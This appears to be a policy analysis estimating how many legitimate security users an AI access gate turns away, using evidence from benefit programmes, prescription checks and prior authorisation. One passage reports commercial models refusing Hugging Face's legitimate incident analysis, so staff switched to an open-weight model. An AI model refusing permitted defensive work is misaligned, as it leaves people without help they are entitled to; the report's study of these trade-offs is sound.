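By the middle estimates so far, 3,643 of 10,000 legitimate users would get through the identity check, a loss of 64%. Most of the evidence behind that figure comes from people claiming benefits. AI users may have better computer skills and an employer who can apply for them, which would lower the loss. They may also need an answer within the hour and have another model to turn to, which would raise it. Studies of doctors and scientists who faced checks at work help show how large these effects are.

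### Skill, employers, urgency and privacy

Digital skill should reduce the loss of legitimate users, since a security engineer is less likely than an average benefit claimant to be stopped by an upload page or a hardware key. But skill mainly helps with long forms and failed photos. It doesn't help a one-person firm that needs two certified testers or someone who has no passport.

Employers probably reduce losses at the documents stage but may increase them at the application stage. They already hold many of the documents a gate requires and can pay someone to fill in the form, which a benefit claimant usually has to do alone. But an engineer whose administrator never applies gets no access, however much she needs it.

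Urgent need raises the loss in the first hours and days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, in July, an AI agent broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Two-day approval, Anthropic's target for its lowest tier, would have been too slow.

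Late approval usually matters less for a benefit than for AI access, because someone who receives food stamps a month late still gets the later payments. For AI users, urgency greatly affects the loss rate one day after the first block but affects it much less at 30 days. Urgency may even increase applications later, if people who were blocked during an emergency want to be ready for the next one.

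Privacy worries also increase the loss of legitimate users. Hugging Face listed as a second advantage of GLM-5.2 that no attacker data or credentials left its own servers. A gate can add to these worries by linking a named person to prompts about a client's weaknesses. The identity estimate already assumes that 5% to 30% of users are unwilling to show who they are, so privacy is a reason to choose a higher figure within that range rather than add a separate loss. Firms that would never send client data to an outside model don't belong in the starting count.

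### High stakes: prescription checks in Kentucky

Some AI users have more at stake than benefit claimants, and some have less. Verification gates turn away fewer legitimate users when those users have more at stake, and a rule for American doctors shows how strong this effect can be.

In July 2012, Kentucky began requiring doctors to register with a state database and check it before prescribing many opioid painkillers. The database lists the controlled drugs a patient has received, so a doctor can spot someone collecting opioids from several prescribers. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, used insurance records to compare emergency departments in Kentucky with those in 34 states without such a rule. The share of visits that led to an opioid prescription fell by 2.3 percentage points from 26%, a relative drop of about 9%.

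The rule could have this effect because doctors saw something worrying in the database or because they decided that logging in wasn't worth the trouble. To separate the two, Alpert and colleagues looked at patients who had filled no opioid prescription in the previous six months. The database gave doctors no reason to refuse these patients, so hassle should explain any fall. Prescriptions to them fell by 1.5 points (6.8%), compared with 3.5 points (10.6%) for patients with a recent prescription. After comparing patients with similar types of diagnosis, the researchers attributed 69% of the overall fall to hassle and 31% to information. Hassle alone therefore reduced prescribing by about 6%.

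The effect depended heavily on how much the patient needed the drug:

| Diagnosis | Share who got opioids before the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids clearly appropriate, such as a fracture | 64% | No significant change |
| Unclear | 21% | Fell by 2 points (10%) |
| Opioids clearly inappropriate, such as low back pain | 38% | Fell by 6 points (16%) |

In the clearly appropriate cases, the data rule out a fall of more than 1.44 points, or about 2% of prescriptions. Doctors were willing to do the check when it mattered, as the theory of ordeals predicts. This result is also good evidence that a short check will turn away few professionals who have a strong reason to pass it.

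The result is less reassuring for patients with an unclear diagnosis, who accounted for about 80% of visits. Some of those who missed out on the drug may have needed it, but Alpert and colleagues had no measure of pain, so they couldn't tell how many.

Doctors also had stronger reasons to comply than most AI users do. The law required the check, and doctors could delegate it to staff. The share of licensed prescribers who had registered rose from 33% to about 95% within a few months. Even so, Alpert and colleagues cite other research on Kentucky in which some doctors who rarely prescribed opioids stopped prescribing them. Occasional users of an AI capability may likewise stop using it.

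The 6% measures lost prescriptions rather than lost doctors. The same doctor might run the check for a broken arm and skip it for a sprain, so the figure is a better guide to a small check that users must repeat for each task than to an application they make once.

Prescribing in Kentucky was already falling faster than elsewhere, and when the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect fell from 5.2 points to 2.7. Some doctors may also have prescribed less because they felt watched, and this method counts that reduction as an effect of hassle. Ukert and Polsky (2023) studied similar rules in several states and found that only the broadest ones reduced prescribing, so a milder check may have little effect.

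### Prior authorisation and the provider's incentives

Prior authorisation is closer to an application with evidence. Before an insurer will pay for certain drugs, the doctor must ask for approval and explain why the patient needs them. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studied these rules in Medicare's drug insurance. The programme assigns people on low incomes to a default plan at random, and the plans restrict different drugs, so the researchers could compare similar people who did and didn't face a restriction.

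The requirement reduced use of a drug by 26.9%. Roughly half of the people it kept from taking the drug took a related one instead, and the other half took none.

The 27% figure combines patients who were refused with those who never asked, so it is best used as a check on the total loss from a gate, not as an estimate for one stage. It is not the share of legitimate patients the rule wrongly turned away, because some of the 27% may have had a weak case for the drug and others may have done just as well on a cheaper one.

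Brot and colleagues also estimated that without the restrictions, drug spending would be $96 a year higher per person and paperwork costs would be $10 lower. The restrictions therefore save almost ten times what they cost in paperwork, but this comparison leaves out any harm to people who went without a drug that would have helped them. In the paper's 2023 version, the researchers also used people's choices to weigh the savings against the value of the lost drugs, but the 2024 abstract doesn't repeat that claim. An AI company would similarly leave out any harm to the legitimate users it turned away if it compared the misuse a gate prevents only with the cost of reviewing applications.

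An insurer saves money when a patient gives up on an expensive drug, but an AI company loses revenue when a customer leaves, so it has a reason to fix a confusing form. This should reduce the number of legitimate users it loses over time. The incentive is weak if the company can't identify those users, or if it expects a single case of misuse to cost more than their subscriptions. Both conditions are plausible for a gate on cybersecurity tools.

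### Scientists who work with dangerous microbes

American rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, are similar in purpose to an AI gate. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress tightened control over who could work with them. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined what happened to research on anthrax and Ebola, using a bacterium outside the rules as a control. The review *Pathogen Security* reports their results as the number of papers published for each million dollars of funding:

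| Subject | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| Bacterium outside the rules | 26 | 17 | 35% |

If research on the two regulated microbes had followed the control's trend, anthrax would have fallen to about 11 papers and Ebola to about 9. The actual figures were 73% lower for anthrax and 34% lower for Ebola.

The rules can't explain all of this decline. Funding for bioterrorism research grew rapidly after 2001, and some of the new money probably went on buildings and training that produced papers much later or not at all. The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose. Research on the two faced the same rules, so the rules alone don't explain why the decline was so much larger for one than for the other.

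These figures measure how much research each dollar bought, not how many scientists gave up, so an analyst can't derive a loss rate from them. They do suggest that a gate can place a large burden on people who pass it. An analyst should count that burden separately from the lost users.

### When another model can do the job

A user whom one company turns away may switch to another model (displacement). Companies can restrict the models they run, but not an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. How much a user loses by switching to an open-weight model depends largely on how far it lags behind the restricted ones.

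Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a firm that can't use Chinese models has a weaker substitute for closed models.

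The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the older GLM-5.2 and estimated a gap of four to seven months. Price is unlikely to stop people switching to open-weight models, because GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved.

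An average gap can mislead for a particular task. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so the best open-weight model overall may be a poor substitute when a tester needs exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, initially limited access to selected security partners, so a substitute can also be gated.

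Raschka's figure also compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use. If a company puts its gate on a more powerful model, the open-weight substitute may be more than three months behind.

A good substitute increases the number of people who leave because it reduces what they gain by staying. Let v be the value of the gated capability to a user, s the share of that value she can get elsewhere and c the effort of getting through the gate. Going through the gate is worthwhile only if:

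(1 − s) × v > c

Suppose the capability would save each of 1,000 legitimate users 20 hours of work. Passing the gate would take 650 of them less than 5 hours and another 150 between 5 and 20 hours, while the other 200 can't pass it. If there is no substitute, the gate turns away only those 200. If another model would save 15 of the 20 hours, the gated one saves only 5 more, so the gate turns away the 150 as well.

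| | No substitute | Substitute saves 15 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Users who leave | 200 | 350 |
| Hours each of them loses | 20 | 5 |
| Total hours they lose | 4,000 | 1,750 |

The loss rate rises from 20% to 35%, but the total harm to those who leave falls by more than half. An estimate should therefore separate displaced users from those who go without.

A reasonable starting assumption is that half of lost users move elsewhere. About half of the patients who lost a drug under prior authorisation took another one. In Brown, Davis and Pope's study of age checks, about half of the browsing time lost by complying websites moved to other sites. The share should be higher for tasks that open-weight models do well and lower for writing exploits.

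### How to shrink a published effect

Journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a trial that found no effect, so published effects tend to be too large. The problem is worse for small trials, where chance can easily produce a large apparent effect.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) measured this problem in *RCTs to Scale*. They collected all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to things like government letters and forms. The trials covered 23 million people. Because the collection included the failures, selective publication couldn't inflate the average. They then compared that average with the one from similar trials in academic journals.

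| Trials | Average gain in take-up | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 points | 33.4% |
| Nudge units | 1.4 points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest came from differences in what the trials tested.

These results give a simple way to scale down a published effect. The gap between the two averages is 7.3 points, and 70% of that is 5.1. Subtracting 5.1 from 8.7 leaves 3.6 points, or about 40% of the published average. If a small academic trial finds that a clearer notice raised applications by 10 points, a more realistic forecast is about 4. If the planned change is also as modest as a typical nudge-unit trial, the forecast falls to about 1.6, because the nudge units' average gain was 16% of the academic one.

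An analyst shouldn't apply the same discount to every study. Bhargava and Manoli tested their tax notices on 35,050 people, so chance is a much less likely explanation for their result than it would be in a trial of 300. The school-meals pilot has a different weakness. The government commissioned it to evaluate a policy, which makes selective publication less of a concern, but its estimate is imprecise. A weighted average deals with this better than a flat discount:

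shrunken effect = w × study's effect + (1 − w) × effect expected from other evidence

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the study's standard error, and τ is how much the true effect typically varies between settings. The fall in the pilot was 9.1 points, with a standard error of about 3.6. If other evidence pointed to a fall of 5 points and τ were 3, w would be 0.41 and the shrunken effect would be 6.7 points. As a share of the 51.1% of eligible children approved under the usual rules, the loss would be 13% instead of 18%. The values of 5 and 3 are invented, and a larger τ would keep the estimate closer to the original result.

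### Why adding a burden is not the reverse of removing one

DellaVigna and Linos studied attempts to increase take-up, whereas an AI gate adds a requirement. Even an accurate estimate of what happens when an agency removes a burden may poorly predict what happens when a company adds the same one.

One reason is that obstacles overlap. Suppose a long form would stop 40 of 100 users and a document requirement would also stop 40, including 30 of the same people. If a gate has both requirements, shortening the form lets in only 10 more people, because the other 30 still lack the document. But adding the long form to a service with no gate would turn away 40. A trial that shortened the form on the existing gate would therefore understate the effect of introducing the long form by three-quarters.

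Unlike Bhargava and Manoli's taxpayers, people affected by a new AI gate already use the capability and know what it is worth to them, so a larger share of them may be willing to fill in a form.

People are also more likely to notice an added burden than a removed one. Someone who gave up on a benefit years ago may never learn that the form is now shorter, but a user can't miss a gate that blocks her work. Adding a burden therefore has a faster and possibly larger effect than removing one. Existing users may also have built their work around the capability, which gives them a reason to apply but could leave them angry enough to switch providers.

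Some of these reasons call for a higher estimate and others for a lower one, so there is no standard correction. The best evidence comes from comparing people who face a requirement with similar people who don't, as Brot and colleagues did, because this comparison doesn't depend on how people react to a change.

### Adjusted ranges for two kinds of user

The differences between claimants and AI users matter most when they occur together. Someone who does security work every week probably has the skill, the documents and a strong reason to apply. An occasional user may have none of these and be happy to use another model. The table gives a separate range for each group, with the middle value in brackets.

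| Loss at each stage | Regular professional users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Do not apply | 10–30% (20%) | 40–60% (50%) |
| Do not supply documents | 5–20% (10%) | 10–30% (20%) |
| Do not pass the identity check | 9–24% (16%) | 9–47% (24%) |
| All three combined | 22–57% (40%) | 51–85% (70%) |

These figures are judgements based on the evidence above. For regular users, the low end of the range for not applying is 10%, twice the share of Kentucky prescribers who had not registered after a few months, because AI users have no legal duty to apply and have more alternatives. The range for documents is lower than for claimants because employers hold much of the evidence. The range for identity uses the lower half of each earlier identity estimate. For occasional users, the ranges for documents and identity are the same as the earlier ones, but the range for not applying uses only the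 upper part of the earlier range.

The 27% loss from prior authorisation falls near the bottom of the combined range for regular users, as one would expect, since doctors already know about the procedure and don't have to photograph their passports. The ends of the combined ranges are unlikely because every stage would need to have its lowest or highest loss at the same time.

The overall loss depends on the mix of users. If 3,000 of 10,000 legitimate users are regular professionals and 7,000 are occasional users, the middle values imply that the gate turns away 61% of them. But if the professionals account for 90% of the legitimate work people would do with the capability, and users within each group do similar amounts, the gate stops 43% of that work.

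## Estimate which groups lose access most

A gate that turns away 61% of legitimate users overall may admit most salaried security engineers and hardly any freelancers. To predict which groups lose access most, an analyst needs to know how much each group would gain from the capability and how hard the gate is for that group to pass. Researchers disagree about whether the people who drop out mostly have little to gain.

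### When an ordeal deters the right people

An ordeal that takes everyone about the same effort should deter the people who gain least. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that the sorting works even better when the burden is lighter for people who gain more. Their example is a rule that Medicaid pays for treatment only in hospital. The rule is a small burden on a gravely ill patient, who would usually choose to be in hospital anyway, while someone with a minor complaint would rather stay at home. But an ordeal that works well on average can still fail some of the people who need help most. The Medicaid rule also affected a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, and President Reagan had it waived for her.

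The argument fails if applying is much harder for those with the most to gain. In this invented example, a gated capability would save each of four legitimate users some time, and each applies only if it would save more time than applying takes.

| User | Hours saved | Equal cost | Applies? | Unequal cost | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 10 | Yes | 45 | No |
| Ben | 20 | 10 | Yes | 24 | No |
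| Chloe | 8 | 10 | No | 5 | Yes |
| Dan | 4 | 10 | No | 2 | Yes |

If costs are equal, Chloe and Dan lose access, and they would have saved 12 hours between them. The costs might be unequal because Ana and Ben work alone, while Chloe and Dan's employer has a compliance department. In that case Ana and Ben lose access, and they would have saved 60 hours between them. The loss rate is 50% in both cases, but the users who lose access give up five times as many hours when costs are unequal.

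For one user to drop out while another who gains less stays, the difference in their burdens must be larger than the difference in their gains. Ana's burden could therefore rise without reversing the sorting. If applying took her 30 hours, she would still apply.

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows how the type of burden can determine which groups lose access most. A long wait may deter people with well-paid jobs more than people without work, which helps direct a benefit to the poor. A complicated form may do the opposite if the people who most need the benefit find it hardest to complete. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) adds that the result depends on how many people in each group are close to giving up. If nearly all the casual users have already left, one more form can deter only the committed ones.

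Nichols and Zeckhauser had another reason to accept ordeals: when an ordeal keeps out people who don't need a benefit, the government can afford to pay more to those who do. An AI company gains much less when a casual but legitimate user leaves. Reviewers may have fewer applications to read, but the other users don't get a better model.

A gate can also be hard to get through because the company is checking applicants carefully. Kleven and Kopczuk (2011), in *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits*, treat complexity as a by-product of screening. A stricter check may be better at telling who qualifies, so fewer people are wrongly accepted (inclusion errors). But it also demands more of applicants, so some who qualify never apply (exclusion errors).

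Suppose a gate admits 6,650 legitimate users and 50 attackers, and the company starts asking for a redacted report from a past security test. If the requirement stops 20 of the attackers and 600 of the legitimate users, the company turns away 30 legitimate users for each attacker it stops. Some of those legitimate users may be good testers whose clients don't let them share reports.

Kleven and Kopczuk also concluded in their 2008 working paper that larger benefits generally screen people better than complexity does. That finding is hard to apply to an AI gate because a more powerful capability would also attract attackers.

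### Small ordeals that sorted well

Alatas and colleagues tested an application requirement in an Indonesian programme that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In 200 randomly chosen villages, households had to go to a registration site, wait in line and answer questions about their possessions. In another 200, officials listed households that might qualify, visited them at home and enrolled those who passed the same test. Applying cost the average household about $1.70 in time and travel.

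Poorer households were much more likely to apply. The application rate was 61% for households near the bottom of the range of consumption (the 5th percentile), 39% in the middle and 10% near the top (the 95th percentile). The villages with applications also did better at reaching the poor:

| Households | Received the benefit where they had to apply | Received it where officials chose whom to visit |
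|---|---|---|
| Poorest 5% | 16% | 7% |
| Richer half | 1% | 2.5% |

The researchers also randomly varied the distance to the registration site. Cutting the average distance from 1.8 kilometres to 0.3 raised applications by 15%, with no detectable difference between rich and poor, although the estimate was imprecise. Alatas and colleagues think richer households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test, so even a small burden put them off. Staff had held meetings beforehand to explain that the programme was for the very poor and to give examples of the questions.

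An AI company could use the same effect against attackers. If attackers expect to fail a check, a short form may deter them as much as a long one. But it would also deter legitimate users who expect to fail, and many who have been refused before may expect that.

The Indonesian result is also less favourable to gates than it looks. Applications reached more of the poorest families because the officials' own list had missed so many of them. Compared with a simulated system in which officials interviewed everyone, the villages with applications appeared to miss more of the very poor, though the evidence was weak. A new AI gate usually replaces open access, so it can't bring in legitimate users whom the old system overlooked.

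Dupas, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism*, tested a different small ordeal in Kenya. They recruited 1,118 parents of young children at health clinics and offered them chlorine solution to make their drinking water safe. One group could buy it at half price, about 15 US cents a bottle. A second group got free bottles, the second delivered to their homes. A third got 12 vouchers, one for each month, to exchange for free solution at a local shop or the clinic.

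J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya* reports that 34% of households given free bottles of chlorine had it in their water when researchers visited three to five months later, about the same share as households given vouchers. Families redeemed 40% of the vouchers, so the voucher programme gave away much less chlorine for about the same amount of use. The vouchers screened out 88% of the households that would have taken free chlorine and not used it. Poorer households were also more likely to redeem their vouchers.

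This is strong evidence that a small ordeal can work as the theory predicts. But the parents didn't have to prove anything and could use a voucher close to home, so the effort was small and probably similar for most of them. An AI gate that asks users to confirm once a month that they still need a capability would be comparable, but one that requires two certified testers would burden users much more unequally.

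### Why studies of disability benefits and food stamps differ

Deshpande and Li studied what happened when the US government closed 118 local Social Security offices. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide whether applicants are disabled. The researchers compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose office would close some years later.

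After the closures, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The average postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals each quarter. This implies that about 79% of the people who stopped applying would have qualified, compared with about 55% of applicants in the comparison areas. The calculation assumes that the closures didn't make the remaining applications less likely to succeed, for instance by leaving people with less help with the forms.

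The effect varied widely with how the government judged people's cases:

| Applicants | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Rejected at first but approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, with a condition that might improve | 17% |
| Approved at first, with a condition not expected to improve | 3% |

People with the most severe conditions kept applying because they could be fairly confident of approval. Deshpande and Li suggest that many of those with the mildest conditions also kept applying because, with few skills and poor job prospects, they found even a small chance of benefits worthwhile. Applications fell most among people who qualified but had trouble proving it. At an AI gate, the closest equivalent is someone who does real security work but has no certificate or public record of it.

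Whether the closures did harm overall depends on who counts as deserving. Using the government's standard of disability, Deshpande and Li estimate that the social costs were 5.4 times the benefits. If only people with the most severe conditions count, the closures were a net gain. An AI company could similarly make its gate look better by deciding after launch that the users it lost didn't matter.

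Finkelstein and Notowidigdo got a seemingly opposite result in a trial of about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who had Medicaid and probably qualified for food stamps. Those who enrolled because of a letter or help by phone were less needy than those who enrolled without either. They qualified for smaller payments, had been less ill, and were more likely to be white and to have English as their main language. This suggests that the difficulty of applying had mostly kept out people with less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict.

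But about 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they were needier than the callers on all these measures. The trial therefore shows who responds to an offer of help, not everyone the application process keeps out.

The two studies can both be right because they observed different people. Closing an office took help away from people who would have used it, while the letters offered help to people who weren't enrolled, and the needier ones were less likely to respond. The tasks also differed. Disability applicants must submit extensive paperwork and give access to their medical records, so losing an adviser may matter more to them than to someone applying for food stamps.

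The studies also measured need differently. Deshpande and Li looked at whether applicants met the disability standard and at their education and earnings, while Finkelstein and Notowidigdo looked at illness and the size of the food stamp payment. Neither study tested which of these differences matters most.

A new AI gate is more like the office closures than the food stamp trial, because it adds a burden. The trial is a better guide to who would come back if the company later sent reminders or offered help. The users who respond may not be those with the greatest need.

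### Education, health and mental load

In the areas that lost a Social Security office, applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school, 7% among those who had and 5% among college graduates. They also fell by 11% among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year and 4% among those who had earned over $25,000. Education and earnings tend to go together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. But applications from college graduates didn't fall much at any level of disability, which suggests that the education gap wasn't simply a difference in health.

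Poor health can make applying harder even as it increases the need for help. After the closures, the number of people receiving benefits for mental conditions fell by 19%, compared with 13% for physical ones. Sicker people in the food stamp trial were also less likely to call. Neither result proves that illness was the cause, since sick people may differ from others in income or education. Applications also fell by 13% among younger adults but only 5% among people over 50, which is the opposite of what frailty alone would predict.

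Another possible cause is what the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir call a "bandwidth tax". They argue that poverty takes up so much attention that poor people fail to do things that would benefit them greatly, such as applying for help. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's results are consistent with this, because they suggest that people underestimated what they would gain from applying and that needier people underestimated it by more. But the two researchers inferred this from who enrolled and did not measure anyone's attention.

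Deshpande and Li's results also suggest that time is only part of the burden. For the lost hours alone to have deterred people, applicants would have had to value their time at about $100 an hour, but they had earned only about $15,000 a year on average before applying. An AI company that estimates its gate's burden from the minutes users spend on the form will probably underestimate how many give up.

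Most security professionals are well educated, so education probably matters less at an AI gate than in a benefits office. Mental load may still matter a great deal. A freelancer who has to find clients, do the work and send the invoices has less attention left for an application than a company with staff to handle it.

### Losses that follow from the written rules

A gate's own rules can exclude a whole group, whatever its members are willing to do. If e is the share of a group that the rules exclude, and d is the share of the others who drop out or fail, then:

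group loss rate = e + (1 − e) × d

If the rules exclude 30% of a group and 46% of the rest drop out or fail, the group's loss rate is 62%. The table covers the e term of the formula, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's current rules for security work.

| Group | Written rule | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Anthropic's higher tiers and OpenAI's Daybreak Red don't take applications from individuals | No approved access for writing exploits, apart from OpenAI's exceptions |
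| Small testing firms without accreditation | Firms with no other qualifying credential need two certified testers and a registration at least a year old | One-person and newly registered firms can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access |
| Under-18s | OpenAI's individual identity check is only for adults | No individual Daybreak access |
| Adult students | No rule aimed at students | No automatic loss |
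| People in unsupported regions | Daybreak is available only in some regions | No Daybreak access |
| People without accepted ID | Both companies check individuals' government ID, and Anthropic requires the physical original | No individual access until they get one |
| Disabled users | No rule aimed at disabled people | No automatic loss |
| Free-plan users | Individuals need a paid plan, or Anthropic's API | No access until they pay |

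Some of these people may not belong in the starting count. If a company doesn't offer its models in their country, or bars minors from the whole service, they couldn't use the models even without the gate. But a 17-year-old who is allowed to use ChatGPT to prepare for a security competition and can't get Daybreak has lost access because of the gate.

ID rules can exclude people who live in a supported country. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* describes a separate check that OpenAI announced for API customers in April 2025. It required an ID issued by a country that the API supported, so a researcher who had moved to a supported country with only a passport from an unsupported one would have failed. Each ID could also verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a consultant setting up accounts for several small clients within that period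 would have needed someone else's ID for all but one.

### Losses that have to be inferred

No study has measured how many people in these groups give up at an AI gate, so the estimates below adapt the earlier ranges for regular professional and occasional users. They cover only people the rules don't exclude, and the middle value of each range is in brackets.

| Group | Estimated loss | Reasoning |
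|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers doing defensive work | 26–63% (46%) | Regular users, but with the document losses of benefit claimants |
| Small firms that can meet the rules | 46–63% (55%) | Upper half of the range for independent researchers |
| Adult students on a paid plan | 51–85% (70%) | Occasional users |
| Free-plan users who are willing to pay | 22–57% (40%) | Regular users, since paying suggests a strong need |

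Independent researchers have nobody to collect their evidence or buy a security key for them, so their loss rate should be higher than the 40% for regular professionals as a whole. They may also have fewer ways around a technical fault. *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post by Alenezi on OpenAI's forum, describes a certified bug bounty hunter's identity check that kept failing and restarting. Another user in the thread had trouble on Windows and Android but succeeded on an Apple device. Two reports can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that someone with only one device could get stuck, while a company's employee could borrow another.

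Small firms face a legal risk as well as paperwork. Under OpenAI's published terms for organisations, a customer must cover other people's claims against OpenAI if they arise from use of the customer's approved access in breach of those terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A large company can ask its lawyers and insurers about this, but the owner of a three-person firm may decide the risk is too great. We don't know how many small firms would refuse the terms, so the estimate uses only the upper half of the range.

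Adult students often need a gated capability for a single course or project, so many will settle for an older model's answer. They are also less likely to have certificates or past clients. If a student works through a university account, an administrator has to apply on her behalf and may not do so for one class. Students at a university that already runs a security laboratory could lose access much less often than estimated.

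Free-plan users are probably lost mostly before they apply, when they have to pay for a subscription. In the Kenyan trial, only 12% of households offered chlorine at half price had it in their water, compared with 34% of those who got it free. A charge of 15 cents put off many people who would have used the product. Kenyan parents are too different from AI users for the size of this effect to carry over, but a monthly subscription could also exclude people who would make good use of the capability. If 80% of legitimate free-plan users wouldn't pay, and 40% of the rest were lost at later steps, 88% of the group would lose access.

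The loss among disabled users depends on the disability and on whether there is another way to pass. Camera checks are a barrier for blind people and for people with limited use of their hands, who may find it hard to hold a card steady for a photo or to use a physical security key. Permanent loss should be lower at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic's users can ask staff for help after a failed check.

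The group with the highest loss rate may account for few of the lost users. If a gate for 10,000 legitimate users excludes all 200 who are under 18 and 88% of the 3,000 on the free plan, it turns away 2,640 free-plan users but only 200 minors.

These groups overlap, so adding up their losses would count some people twice. For example, a 17-year-old on a free plan would still have no Daybreak access after paying for a subscription. The analyst should count each person in only one group, assigning people first to exclusions they can't overcome, such as age, and then to those they could overcome with money or time.

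## Turn lost users into costs: a worked estimate

A loss rate measures how many legitimate users a gate turns away, but not how much harm that does. To compare that harm with the misuse the gate prevents, an analyst has to express both in the same unit, usually dollars a year.

This section uses an invented gate on a cybersecurity capability as its example. Without the gate, 10,000 legitimate security practitioners would use the capability, of whom 7,000 work in organisations and 3,000 independently. That number is plausible because in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its verification programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). If there were twice as many practitioners, the costs below would double.

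### From 10,000 practitioners to 5,280

Practitioners have to apply, send documents about their work, pass an identity check and later renew their access once. The estimate covers the year after the renewal. The pass rates in the table are all assumptions. Each lies within the range set earlier for regular professional users, except the one in the last row, which is based on the range for lasting losses at renewal.

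| Stage | Pass rates in the earlier range | Assumed pass rate | People who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 70–90% | 75% | 7,500 |
| Send documents | 80–95% | 85% | 6,375 |
| Pass the identity check | 76–91% | 90% | 5,738 |
| Renew | 91–97% | 92% | 5,279 |

About 5,280 people keep their access, so the loss rate is 47%.

The assumed rates differ from the midpoints of their ranges. The first two are below the midpoint because the independents have nobody to do the paperwork for them. The identity rate is near the top of its range because most of these people work in organisations. At Anthropic, an organisation applies once and its administrators choose who gets access, so a gate like that needs to verify the person applying but not every engineer. The renewal rate of 92% is near the bottom of its range because the range counts only people who never return, while the assumed rate also allows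 for some who lose access for a few weeks.

The loss rate would be 25% if every stage had the best pass rate in its range, and 61% if every stage had the worst.

Pass rates of 95%, 97%, 98% and 99% would give a loss of 11%, but all four are above the top of their ranges, so a company planning a gate would need evidence from its own users to justify them. Rates of 60%, 80%, 85% and 85% would give a loss of 65%, but an application rate of 60% suits a broader group than security practitioners, and a renewal rate of 85% is more typical of the days after a deadline than of the following year. So 25% and 61% are better limits for security practitioners than 11% and 65%.

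### Which stage matters most

Sensitivity analysis tests how much a result depends on each assumption. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) demonstrates it on an invented project by raising equipment costs by 20% and then 40% while keeping everything else the same. Each row of the table similarly changes one of the gate's four pass rates to the best or worst value in its range and keeps the other three at their assumed values.

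| Stage changed | Loss rate with the best pass rate | Loss rate with the worst pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 37% | 51% |
| Send documents | 41% | 50% |
| Pass the identity check | 47% | 55% |
| Renew | 44% | 48% |

The application stage changes the estimate most, by 14 percentage points. It would matter even more if many practitioners needed the capability only occasionally. If half of them didn't apply, the loss rate would be 65%.

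The identity check could raise the loss most, because its assumed pass rate is already near the top of its range. That rate depends on most staff in organisations not having to show ID, so this assumption is worth checking early. If the gate verified every engineer, the pass rate could be much lower than 90%.

Changing one rate at a time can understate the uncertainty, because the same fault may affect several stages. For example, a confusing list of requirements could discourage some people from applying and lead others to send the wrong documents.

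### Two ways to get the loss rate wrong

An analyst who combines stage pass rates with the effect of a whole programme can count the same loss twice. The 27% fall in drug use under prior authorisation already covers every stage of that procedure. Taking 27% off the 5,279 people who remain in the worked example would leave about 3,850 and raise the loss rate from 47% to 61%.

The other mistake is to multiply rates that describe everyone, not just the people who reach each stage. If a survey of all 10,000 practitioners found that 15% couldn't supply the documents, multiplying would still give a loss rate of 47%. The true loss rate would be 38% if none of those 1,500 people would have applied, and 50% if all of them would. Researchers therefore have to ask the same people both whether they would apply and whether they have the documents.

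### What a lost user loses

The value of access is how much more a user gains from the gated capability than from the best ungated alternative. If the gated capability would save a tester $4,000 worth of work a year and an open-weight model would save her $3,000, losing access costs her $1,000 a year.

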